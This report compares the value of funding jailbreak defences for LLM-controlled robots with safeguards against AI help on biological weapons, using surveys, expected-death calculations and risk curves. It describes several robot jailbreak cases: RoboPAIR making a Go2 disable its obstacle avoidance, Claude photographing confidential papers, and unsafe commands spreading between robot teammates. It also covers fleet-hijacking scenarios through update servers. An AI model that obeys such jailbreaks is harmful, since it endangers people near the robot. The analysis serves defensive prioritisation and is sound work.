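Many of those dangers come from commands that look harmless. In an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues, for example, Claude used a robot's camera to photograph confidential material. A request to photograph something on a desk doesn't contain a secret, and taking pictures is a normal job for a robot, so Claude may not have recognised that the photograph would reveal the kind of information it refuses to give in text.

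Physical commands have the same problem, since "move forward" can be safe or dangerous depending on who is in the way. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that a delivery robot should keep out of a construction site, while a rescue robot may need to go in. Feng and colleagues add that text filters don't check whether a movement stays within the limits of the robot's hardware.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, more attacks succeeded when the safety filter saw the robot's camera image as well as the request. With Llama Guard, the share of attacks that created the hazard rose from 20.10% to 28.55%, and EMBGuard also did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of what the camera sees in a home is harmless, which may bias the filter towards judging the request safe. The filters also blocked fewer safe tasks when they had the image, which fits that explanation.

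RoboGuard also doesn't cover some robot foundation models, because it needs a plan that it can translate into logic and these models go straight from an instruction to a movement. Ravichandran and colleagues say that such models need their own guardrails.

### How experts rank the work

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which work researchers would fund. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security work, and 53 took part. They rated each area's importance by how strongly they agreed, from one to five, that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They rated its tractability by how strongly they agreed, on the same scale, that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable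 progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to give each area a score out of 25.

"Robotics and embodied AI safety" was on the list but received too few ratings to be ranked, so its missing rank doesn't mean the experts thought it unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues asked the experts to rate only areas they knew about, and most of them specialised in machine learning or computer science. The closest ranked area is probably the use of control theory, the mathematics of keeping physical systems stable, in AI safety. It came 72nd of 76, with 3.09 for importance and 2.60 for tractability.

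| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score out of 25 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2nd |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4th |
| Defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51st |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks during training | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.08 | 62nd |
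| Control theory in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 72nd |
| Robotics and embodied AI safety | Too few ratings | Too few ratings | None | Unranked |

In the survey, tests of whether models can help with weapons ranked second, but these tests only measure the danger. The areas closest to the safeguards themselves, jailbreak defences and limits on what models learn, ranked 51st and 62nd. The survey is therefore better evidence for measuring how much models help with weapons than for building more filters on dangerous information.

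Even the second place is fragile, because only three people rated the tests. If one of them had scored the tests a point lower on each question, they would have dropped to 14th. Four people rated jailbreak defences. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

The threshold of 100 deaths also works against robots, unless an expert adds up many small incidents.

More recent research priorities also favour biology. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting on AI safety research priorities, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the resulting agenda. Its executive summary warns about biological and chemical misuse but doesn't mention robots. For biological and chemical security, the agenda recommends studies of uplift, filters on training data, ways to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and screening of DNA orders. It also calls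 for research on hidden instructions that hijack AI agents. That research might protect robots from text planted in front of their cameras.

The omission suggests that robot safety has few advocates where people set these agendas, as one would expect of a neglected field. It isn't a judgment that robot work is worth less, because nobody at the meeting had to divide a budget between robots and biology.

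### Who would pay without outside funding

Neglect of robot safety by AI safety funders matters less if someone else will pay for the work. A manufacturer whose robot injures someone may face lawsuits, lost sales, higher insurance premiums or a recall order, so it has a reason to spend money on preventing further injuries.

A pandemic is different because a company that contributed to one would go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims. The extra harm in Righetti's scenario averages about $100 billion a year, and a single bad pandemic would cost far more. Most of the loss would fall on people who had never used the company's product. The company's financial incentive to prevent a pandemic is therefore much too weak. It would also be hard to prove which chatbot, if any, had helped the attacker.

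This is one of the better reasons to put philanthropic money into biological risk first. But AI companies voluntarily spend money on biological safeguards, so companies sometimes act even when their incentives are weak.

Robot makers also have weak incentives to prevent some of the harms from jailbreaks. After a jailbreak, the manufacturer can blame the attacker, the developer of the language model or the owner who left the robot in a public lobby. If the attacker can't be found and the others blame each other, the victim may wait years for compensation. Privacy violations may never come to light. For example, a domestic abuser who uses his own robot to watch his partner is unlikely to report it.

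Technical standards have been slow to address deliberate attacks on robots. Feng and colleagues trace robot safety back to standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 10218, which deal with hardware failures and software faults. A later one, ISO/TS 15066, limits the force and pressure that a robot working beside people may apply to a human body. Engineers have traditionally treated deliberate attacks as a separate subject, although a collision does the same harm whether a fault or an attacker caused it. A 2024 technical report on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, began to bring the two subjects together.

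European law is moving in the same direction, on a long timetable. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 with a start date of January 2027, requires manufacturers to protect safety-related controls against tampering. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers the security of most products that contain software. It set September 2026 as the date when manufacturers must start reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and December 2027 as the start date for most other duties.

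These laws should push companies to fix security flaws like those in Unitree's robots. They will probably do less about jailbreaks, because a robot with secure software can still obey someone who tells it that it's in a film. Regulators also need an accepted test to decide whether a robot resists jailbreaks well enough. A small grant to fund such a test could have a larger effect by influencing what manufacturers spend.

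### Speed limits, stop buttons and security fixes

Robot makers can reduce the injuries jailbreaks cause without preventing every jailbreak. The energy of a collision rises with the square of speed, so halving a robot's speed cuts that energy to a quarter. A limit on speed or force works whether the dangerous command came from a jailbreak, a software fault or an honest mistake, and it doesn't depend on working out what the user intended.

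The limit has to be somewhere the language model can't change. RoboPAIR got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, and a separate safety controller could have prevented this. Feng and colleagues recommend combining checks on the model with hardware that blocks unsafe commands, and describe the robot's physical parts as the last line of defence.

Physical limits make robots less useful, because a slow robot does less work and one that can't push hard may be unable to lift a patient or open a heavy door. The limits also don't prevent many harms. A robot can poison food, start a fire or photograph someone in the shower without moving fast, and Huang, Yang and colleagues' robot arm carried out 12 harmful commands with its speed limits on. A stop button helps only if someone nearby sees the danger in time.

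Ordinary security fixes deal with attackers who bypass the language model. Feng and colleagues describe attacks that use false signals to hide obstacles from a robot's laser scanner or make the robot miscalculate its location. For a robot that only carries parcels, speed limits and security fixes would probably prevent more injuries per dollar than a better guardrail. The case for guardrails is stronger for robots that cook, handle medicines or work in people's bedrooms, because even their slow, gentle movements can do serious harm.

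Manufacturers already know how to build speed limits and stop buttons, and can pay for them. Outside money would add more by improving the shared evidence on guardrails. A larger version of Wang and colleagues' test could include attackers who adapt to each guardrail, thousands of safe tasks, and robot foundation models. Six researchers ran the original test entirely in simulation, so a larger version wouldn't have to cost much until it used real robots.

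## Comparing the two in numbers

A funder with $10 million can compare the two problems by estimating how many deaths the money would prevent in each. The calculation multiplies three estimates:

harm prevented per year = added harm × preventable share × purchased share

Added harm is the expected yearly harm from AI misuse beyond what attackers would cause without AI. The preventable share is the part of the added harm that safeguards could remove if someone funded them all. The purchased share is the part of that preventable harm that an extra $10 million would remove, so it depends on how many people already work on the problem and how well their work succeeds.

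The size of the added harm depends on what one compares AI with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI developers use different baselines to estimate this harm, which they call marginal risk. A company that compares each new model with the one before may find only a small increase every time, while the total risk keeps growing. The baseline here is a world where attackers get no help from AI.

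Companies' safety frameworks rarely give a figure for added harm, because most set thresholds for what a model can do and treat those abilities as a proxy for risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more direct approach. Researchers break an attack into steps, and experts give a best guess and a range for how much a model with given abilities would change each step. Righetti did something similar for epidemics, but no such estimate appears to exist for robot jailbreaks.

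### A worked example

This example is illustrative. The biological probabilities come from a survey of experts, and the other inputs are guesses.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.25%, and that strong safeguards would cut it to 0.4%. If each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, AI adds 950 expected deaths a year and safeguards could prevent 850 of them. If $10 million buys 1% of that reduction, it saves 8.5 lives a year on average.

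*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports both the 0.4% and a rise to 1.5% in its abstract, but the two figures come from different scenarios, so the 1.1-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of safeguards.

The 8.5 figure could be too low, because the survey counts any epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, and a real one could kill millions. It could also be too high, because part of the reduction comes from screening DNA orders.

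Suppose that 100,000 LLM-controlled robots work around people, and that a jailbreak causes harm once in every 10,000 robot-years. That makes ten harmful jailbreaks a year. If one in 20 kills one person, they cause an average of 0.5 deaths a year. Defences might prevent half of these deaths, which is a little less than the best practical filter achieved in simulation. With so few people working on the problem, $10 million might buy 40% of that gain, which would prevent 20% of the deaths and save 0.1 lives a year.

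These guesses probably overestimate the harm from robots. Ten harmful compromises a year would likely leave some public record of injuries, and there appears to be none, though there may be well under 100,000 such robots around the public today.

| Case | Added deaths a year | Share that $10 million prevents | Lives saved a year | Multiple of the robot figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot jailbreaks | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 | 1 |
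| Information, expert survey | 950 | 0.89% | 8.5 | 85 |
| Information, one-tenth of the added risk | 95 | 0.89% | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Information, Righetti's reviewers | 6,000 | 0.89% | 54 | 540 |
| Information, Righetti | 12,000 | 0.89% | 107 | 1,070 |

In the main comparison, dangerous information adds 1,900 times as much harm as robot jailbreaks. The money prevents a share of the harm from robot jailbreaks that is about 22 times as large, so the gap in harm prevented narrows to a factor of 85. If the benefits last one year, saving a life costs about $1.2 million through safeguards on dangerous information and $100 million through defences against robot jailbreaks.

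The row with one-tenth of the added risk may be more accurate for mid-2025 models, because far fewer than half of the novices who used them in the laboratory trial finished even its simpler core tasks.

### What would close the gap

With 8.5 million robots at the same rates, there would be 42.5 deaths a year, and preventing 20% of them would save 8.5 lives. This assumes that $10 million would still prevent the same share of harm in a fleet 85 times larger. That could be true of a software filter that every manufacturer adopts, but not of changes to individual machines.

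A fleet compromise could also close the gap. A 1% yearly chance of a compromise that kills about 4,200 people adds 42 expected deaths to the 0.5 from single robots. To kill that many people at 0.05 deaths per robot, the attacker would have to misuse 84,000 of the 100,000 machines. That is hard to imagine while several manufacturers run separate systems and owners can switch their robots off once injuries are reported. The $10 million would also have to prevent a fifth of fleet compromises, and a filter on spoken requests wouldn't stop someone who breaks into the update server.

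The break-even points are much lower if AI adds a tenth as much biological risk.

| What would make the two equal | Expert survey's figures | One-tenth of the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots at the same rates | 8.5 million | 850,000 |
| Deaths in a fleet compromise with a 1% yearly chance | About 4,200 | About 375 |
| Purchased share for information | 0.012% | 0.12% |

At the same rate, an attacker would need to misuse about 7,500 robots to kill 375 people. A single large manufacturer could have that many in use.

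Better robot defences alone can't make the two figures equal. Even if $10 million prevented every robot death in the example, it would save only 0.5 lives a year, a seventeenth of the figure for information safeguards.

Poor spending on information safeguards could close this gap. Robot safety is the better use of $10 million if the same amount spent on information safeguards would avert less than 0.012% of the preventable biological harm. A grant for classifiers that a large AI company would have built anyway could easily fall below that threshold, so the figure of 85 doesn't apply to it.

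### Measures that change the ranking

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four common meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. The worked example uses the last. Other measures can widen the gap or reverse the ranking.

A funder who looks only at the worst case would put safeguards on dangerous information further ahead, since an epidemic could kill millions of people and a single jailbroken robot about ten. But this funder ignores how often deaths occur, and would rank robot jailbreaks just as low if they killed one person every day.

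Which risk is larger depends on the severity threshold. If each fatal robot attack in the example kills one person, the chance of at least one death in a given year is 39%, and $10 million lowers it to 33%. AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic, and the same amount of money lowers that by 0.0085 points. If the threshold is one death, robots are therefore by far the larger risk, and the money reduces it more. At OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, single robots don't count at all, which leaves only dangerous information.

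Counting non-fatal injuries and illnesses widens the lead of information safeguards to 425 times. Robots would injure many more people than they killed, but if every harmful compromise hurts one person, the money spent on robot safeguards prevents only two injuries a year. An epidemic that kills 1% of those it infects would make ten million people ill for every 100,000 deaths, so the money spent on information safeguards prevents an average of 850 illnesses a year. Robots lead only if the funder counts physical injuries but not illnesses.

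The ranking also changes when we compare the danger to one person. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to the engineer Chauncey Starr. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of death, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many. If ten people regularly work or live near each of the 100,000 robots, each person has a one in two million chance of dying in a robot attack in a given year. The 950 expected epidemic deaths, spread over eight billion people, give each person about a one in 8.4 million chance of dying. A nurse who works beside a robot could therefore reasonably worry more about the robot, even though the epidemic is the greater danger to society.

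### Frequency-consequence curves

Industrial safety engineers avoid choosing a single threshold by drawing a frequency-consequence curve, also called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, how often per year an event kills at least N people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so that one death and 100,000 deaths fit on the same graph. Adding up F for every value of N gives the expected deaths per year:

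expected deaths = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

In the worked example, the robot curve starts at 0.5 events a year for one or more deaths and drops to zero from two deaths onwards, because each fatal attack kills one person. The curve for AI's added biological risk stays at 0.0095 up to 100,000 deaths. Smaller attacks would raise its left end, but the survey didn't cover them. The robot curve is about 50 times higher at one death, and the biological curve is higher from two deaths onwards. Adding up F gives 0.5 for robots and 950 for biology, as before.

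Regulators can draw a limit on the same graph. If the limit requires events with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer, one accident with 100 deaths counts as no worse than 100 accidents with one death each. How steep to make the limit is a moral choice. A steeper one is stricter about large accidents and would further favour work on epidemics.

Burnup and Smith explain that safety assessors usually divide risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. Much of British industry takes the boundaries from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, explains how it makes decisions. HSE's benchmark for large accidents is that a single site should have an accident killing 50 or more people no more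 than once in 5,000 years. In the 2000s, HSE estimated that about 50 of some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain exceeded that rate.

In the example, AI's added biological risk is nearly 50 times that benchmark. If the added risk were a tenth as large, it would still be almost five times the benchmark. Single robots meet the benchmark because they never cause 50 deaths. The comparison is loose because HSE's benchmark applies to one industrial site, while the biological forecast covers the whole world.

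*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a threshold as a single pair of values for likelihood and severity. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to one per 114,155 plane-years. The robots in the example kill someone about once in every 200,000 robot-years. That rate per machine is lower than the aviation limit, although a catastrophic plane failure can kill hundreds of people. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that AI risk limits should eventually take the same form, and reports that no AI developer had explicitly set one.

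### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

The simplest reason to worry about many small harms is that they can add up to a large total, but expected deaths already include that total. At half a death a year, robots would take 1,900 years to cause as many deaths as AI's biological contribution causes in an average year.

Kasirzadeh makes a different argument, in which small harms interact. In her "accumulative" account of existential risk from AI, repeated disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and people's trust in one another, until they are so fragile that a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next and society collapses. Most other writing on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, focuses on one decisive event. Her list of contributing harms includes attacks with drones and other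 physical systems, alongside disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs.

If she is right, the formula undervalues some bounded harms. A robot attack that kills nobody could still matter if it made people distrust hospitals or caused a port to shut down during another emergency. The argument seems weak for today's robots, because few essential services would fail without them. It would be stronger if hospitals, farms and ports came to rely on robots and no longer had staff who could take over.

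The same reasoning raises the value of preventing epidemics. COVID-19 strained hospitals, supply chains and public trust at the same time, so a deliberate epidemic could both add to the accumulated damage and deliver the final shock. Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage a society can absorb before it collapses, and leaves that question to other work. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how much her argument should add to either side of the comparison.

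### Small probabilities multiplied by huge harms

Some people distrust any calculation in which a small chance of enormous harm outweighs common, well-understood harms. In the example, the money spent on preventing robot jailbreaks saves about one life in ten years. The money spent on information safeguards has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of preventing an epidemic over the same period, and otherwise achieves nothing.

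One reply is that the underlying risk isn't tiny. People insure their homes against fires that are about as likely in a given year as the epidemics in the survey. The funder's chance of preventing an epidemic is small because $10 million pays for only a hundredth of the work. If 100 funders each made the same grant and returns didn't diminish, together they would remove the whole 0.85 points. If they all refused because each grant alone would almost certainly make no difference, everyone would be less safe.

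A more serious objection is that nobody can measure these probabilities. Righetti's model depends on the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, which he puts at about 0.03 per million without AI's help. If the true share in every group he models were a tenth of what he assumed, the estimated risk would also be a tenth as large, and we could hardly tell from the historical record which figure was right. He points out that experts have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even when using similar models.

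The uncertainty also grows as AI improves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts to estimate the damage from ransomware attacks on businesses at three levels of AI capability. At higher levels, their estimates included more extreme values, because nobody had yet seen such models in use. Language models simulating experts did not show this pattern, so using them could make a forecast look more certain than it is.

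The biological estimate in the example would have to be 85 times too high for the two problems to be equal. An error that large is possible, since the middle half of answers to the institute's follow-up survey spanned a factor of 200. But the estimate could also be too low, and Righetti's central estimate is well above it.

A funder also needs some protection against invented catastrophes. Suppose somebody claims there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that hijacked robots will kill ten million people. Accepting this claim would add 1,000 expected deaths a year to the robot estimate, slightly more than in the biological case, and reverse the ranking. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of receiving it seems to justify the loss.

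Multiplying estimates produces a figure whether they are serious or invented, so the funder has to ask what evidence supports each step. The evidence on epidemics includes natural pandemics, a few past biological attacks and a randomised trial of the laboratory work, although the trial's results were fairly reassuring. There is no comparable evidence for ten million deaths from hijacked robots, and the world doesn't yet have enough capable robots to cause them. That justifies giving the robot claim much less weight for now.

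### The 2026 study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

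For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity for the harm it would cause by 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy and privacy. The table gives the levels for two of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
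| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and "weapons & cyberattacks" shared the highest average score, 3.49. Concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) came next. The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. When all the experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk.

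The average scores can't replace expected deaths. On deaths alone, a robot attack that kills ten people is at level 3 and an epidemic that kills 100,000 is at level 4, so harms one point apart can differ by a factor of 10,000. The 0.05 gap between first and fifth place also means very little.

The probabilities look high. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year, several times the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for an epidemic. Some of the difference may arise because the category is much broader, and an event could count as catastrophic through financial loss alone. Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts were not trained forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that each expert rated risks in their own field.

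Robot misuse is not one of the 24 risks, and no one can isolate it from the published scores. Using a jailbroken robot to cause mass harm would fall under weapons and cyberattacks, a category that also covers lethal autonomous weapons. A jailbreak that made a robot behave unsafely could fall under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", together with data leaks and flaws in ordinary software. Dangerous biological information shares a category with malware and explosives, and Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly also belongs under dangerous capabilities. The study therefore can't show that experts rank either problem above the other.

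The study gives a rough check on the preventable share. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the experts' estimate for catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, a reduction of about 43%. The forecasting survey implied a reduction of 89% for epidemics, though with stronger measures. Using 43% in the worked example would lower the lives saved through information-hazard safeguards from 8.5 to about 4.1 a year, which is 41 times the figure for robots. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague and did not ask which ones would work, so the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

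## Capability and deployment milestones that would change the ranking

Dangerous information ranks above robot jailbreaks partly because few capable robots work near the public, a jailbreak usually affects only one robot, and no robot can yet carry out a complicated attack alone. All three conditions could change. A funder can track them through sales figures, official filings and published tests, and decide in advance how to respond.

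No published source appears to give a number of robots at which jailbreaks should take priority. RAND and Coefficient Giving name robot capabilities that they consider potentially catastrophic, but give no numbers for them. The numerical thresholds below are proposals based on the guesses in the worked example, and a few years of injury records would allow better estimates.

### The number of robots near people

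More robots near people would lead to more attempted attacks and more injuries, even if each attack did no more harm than today. In the worked example, the break-even point is 8.5 million LLM-controlled robots, or 850,000 if AI adds only a tenth as much biological risk as the example assumes. Nobody publishes a count of such robots, so sales are the best available indicator.

The largest robot counts are a misleading guide to the risk from jailbreaks. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, but most of these follow fixed programs or a human operator. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that people bought almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. These were mainly mass-market household machines,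 and a hacked robot vacuum can't do much damage.

Professional service robots matter more. Companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, 24% more than in 2024. Nearly half moved goods, and many of the rest guided visitors or cleaned floors. Sales over the two years total about 450,000, already more than half of 850,000. Most of these robots probably don't take orders through a language model, but a manufacturer could add one in a software update. The number of LLM-controlled robots could therefore jump even if sales don't. But a floor cleaner is less likely to kill anyone than the robots in the worked example.

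Humanoid robots get more attention, but there are far fewer of them and the counts disagree. The federation recorded about 7,000 sales in 2025, counting only robots taller than 140 cm for commercial and professional use. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000, including 4,200 from Unitree. Unitree itself claimed more than 5,500, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?*

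Sales have grown quickly since. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, and a projection of 60,000 for the whole year. GDN Online attributes these figures to Smart Analytics Global, a California research firm.

It is less clear how many of these robots work near the public. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, while Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* puts entertainment, performance, data production and research at over 60%. A robot that dances at a paid event might count as "commercial" in one breakdown and "entertainment" in the other, which could explain some of the difference. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said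 carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work because the buyers wanted them for research or collecting training data.

Smart Analytics Global expects 500,000 humanoid shipments a year by 2030, while Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If shipments grow steadily between each forecaster's two figures, cumulative shipments pass 850,000 in 2030 on the lower forecast and in 2029 on the higher one. Both totals are still far below 8.5 million at the end of 2030. Both forecasts could easily be wrong, since the federation says humanoids still lack a strong business case and often need a remote operator.

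### Driverless cars and shared software

A fleet compromise would raise the maximum harm, because one attack could injure people in many places before anyone could intervene. Driverless taxis are the clearest example of a fleet that shares its software. A 2026 recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 3,791 Waymo vehicles and estimates that 100% of them shared a software defect. According to The Next Web (2026), the filing in effect revealed the size of Waymo's US fleet, which had grown by close to 90% in about eight months. The figure had reached 3,871 by June, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

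These recalls were for ordinary faults, not attacks, but an attacker who found a security flaw in the shared software might also be able to exploit it in every car. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026 in California alone. It also reports that nearly half the miles carried no passenger, so often nobody would be inside to notice a car behaving strangely.

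Central control also makes faults easier to fix. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could apply an interim remedy at once without contacting individual owners, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains. When its cars had trouble with construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving across the fleet. According to a later NHTSA filing, the company began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. But an attacker who controlled the update system could use it to spread malicious software.

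If an attacker took over all 3,871 Waymo cars and one in ten killed somebody before the company regained control, about 390 people would die. A fleet compromise with a 1% yearly chance would have to kill roughly that many people to match the risk from dangerous information, if AI adds a tenth as much biological risk. The 1% is a guess, and Waymo can probably afford better security than the maker of a cheap robot dog.

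Humanoid makers now have fleets of comparable size. AgiBot and Unitree together accounted for about three-quarters of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, and AgiBot announced in March that it had reached 10,000 units. AgiBot's robots may not all run the same software or accept updates from the same server, and a funder would need to know whether they do before treating them as a single target.

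The useful measure is how many robots an attacker could control through a single account, server or software flaw. Companies could publish this number without revealing how their systems work. If it reaches thousands for robots strong enough to kill, that would justify outside security tests of the update system and an independent way to stop the fleet.

### How RAND thinks a fleet attack could become catastrophic

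In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how hijacked robots could cause a catastrophe. They worry about many robots being combined with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An adversary might exploit a flaw common to many robots, or corrupt a software update, and then give the robots goals to pursue intelligently on their own.

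In one scenario, attackers target the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, ground vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas storage tanks. Hijacked vehicles block the roads to keep emergency services out, and hijacked locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping. Most of the physical damage comes from explosives and fuel, so the attackers need explosives as well as control of the robots.

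The worst harm also depends on who the attacker is:

| Attacker | Worst outcome that Vermeer and colleagues consider |
|---|---|
| One person | A single mass-casualty event |
| An organised group | Several mass-casualty events |
| A hostile state | General warfare using people, AI and robots |

This fits the view that a lone person with a jailbroken robot isn't yet a catastrophic threat. A state that can hijack robots across a country could launch a larger attack, but it would probably have skilled hackers, and jailbreak defences would be a small obstacle to them.

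Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. They don't say when such robots might arrive or how likely an attack is, and they note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. RAND also ran four crisis exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), in which a simulated National Security Council committee had to recommend a response. Such exercises can expose gaps in a government's plans, but they don't measure how likely the crisis is.

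The RAND paper isn't fully independent of Coefficient Giving's views. The initiative behind it received gifts made or recommended by several philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings.

Some of the paper's proposed defences would make fleets harder to hijack. Robots could accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals from anyone except an authorised controller. They could also carry a receiver that can trigger a safe shutdown. Requiring wired updates is easier for taxis that return to a depot than for robots in thousands of homes, and it could delay an urgent fix.

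### Attacks from a distance

Most known attacks, including one that exploits a Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's G1, require the attacker to be near the robot. Remote attacks would let far more people try, at less risk of arrest. A clear sign of this change would be a demonstration that someone can use the internet to make an ordinary customer's robot do something dangerous, without the customer's password or help.

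Many robots already have a remote connection that such an attacker could look for. The International Federation of Robotics says that humanoids often need human teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from somewhere else. Teleoperation is a useful backup when the robot's software fails, but anyone who breaks into the connection can control the robot directly. It should become less common as robots improve, though companies may keep it for emergencies.

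An attacker might also reach other robots by talking to just one. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of LLM-controlled robots that coordinate by messaging each other in ordinary language, and found that unsafe behaviour could spread from one misled robot to its teammates without further contact from the attacker. The experiments were mainly in simulation. The robots were also on the same team, so the attack wouldn't automatically reach robots with other owners.

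Jailbreaks that spread from one robot to another would be more worrying if robots from different companies began to exchange free-text messages, for example to share a lift or hand over a parcel. For now, a small grant could fund a test of the problem on a real team of robots. The most obvious defence is to let robots send one another only a fixed set of messages, such as "lift occupied", and to check every request from another robot as strictly as one from a stranger.

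AI systems that find security flaws could make all of these attacks easier. Vermeer and colleagues imagine AI "robot hijacker for hire" services that let people without hacking skills buy control of a robot. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Attackers gain more when a manufacturer is slow to issue updates or has stopped supporting an old model, so the share of robots still receiving security fixes is worth tracking. AI systems already find flaws in software, but there appears to be no public case of one hijacking a fleet of robots.

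### Dexterity and long tasks

A robot could gather components and assemble a weapon without a person's help only if it could plan a long job from one instruction, handle unfamiliar objects and recover from mistakes. Progress in these abilities would undermine one of the reasons the RoboPAIR paper gives for calling the risk non-catastrophic.

The best overview of what robots can do is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. For each of 14 tasks, it rates the best robot available as of February 2026.

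| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied warehouse items; underwater navigation |
| Pilot deployment | Delivering food; transporting a person through a building |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
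| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots navigate much better than they handle objects, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it picks up a glass. A robot could therefore deliver a weapon more easily than it could build one, and an attacker would still need a skilled person to assemble it.

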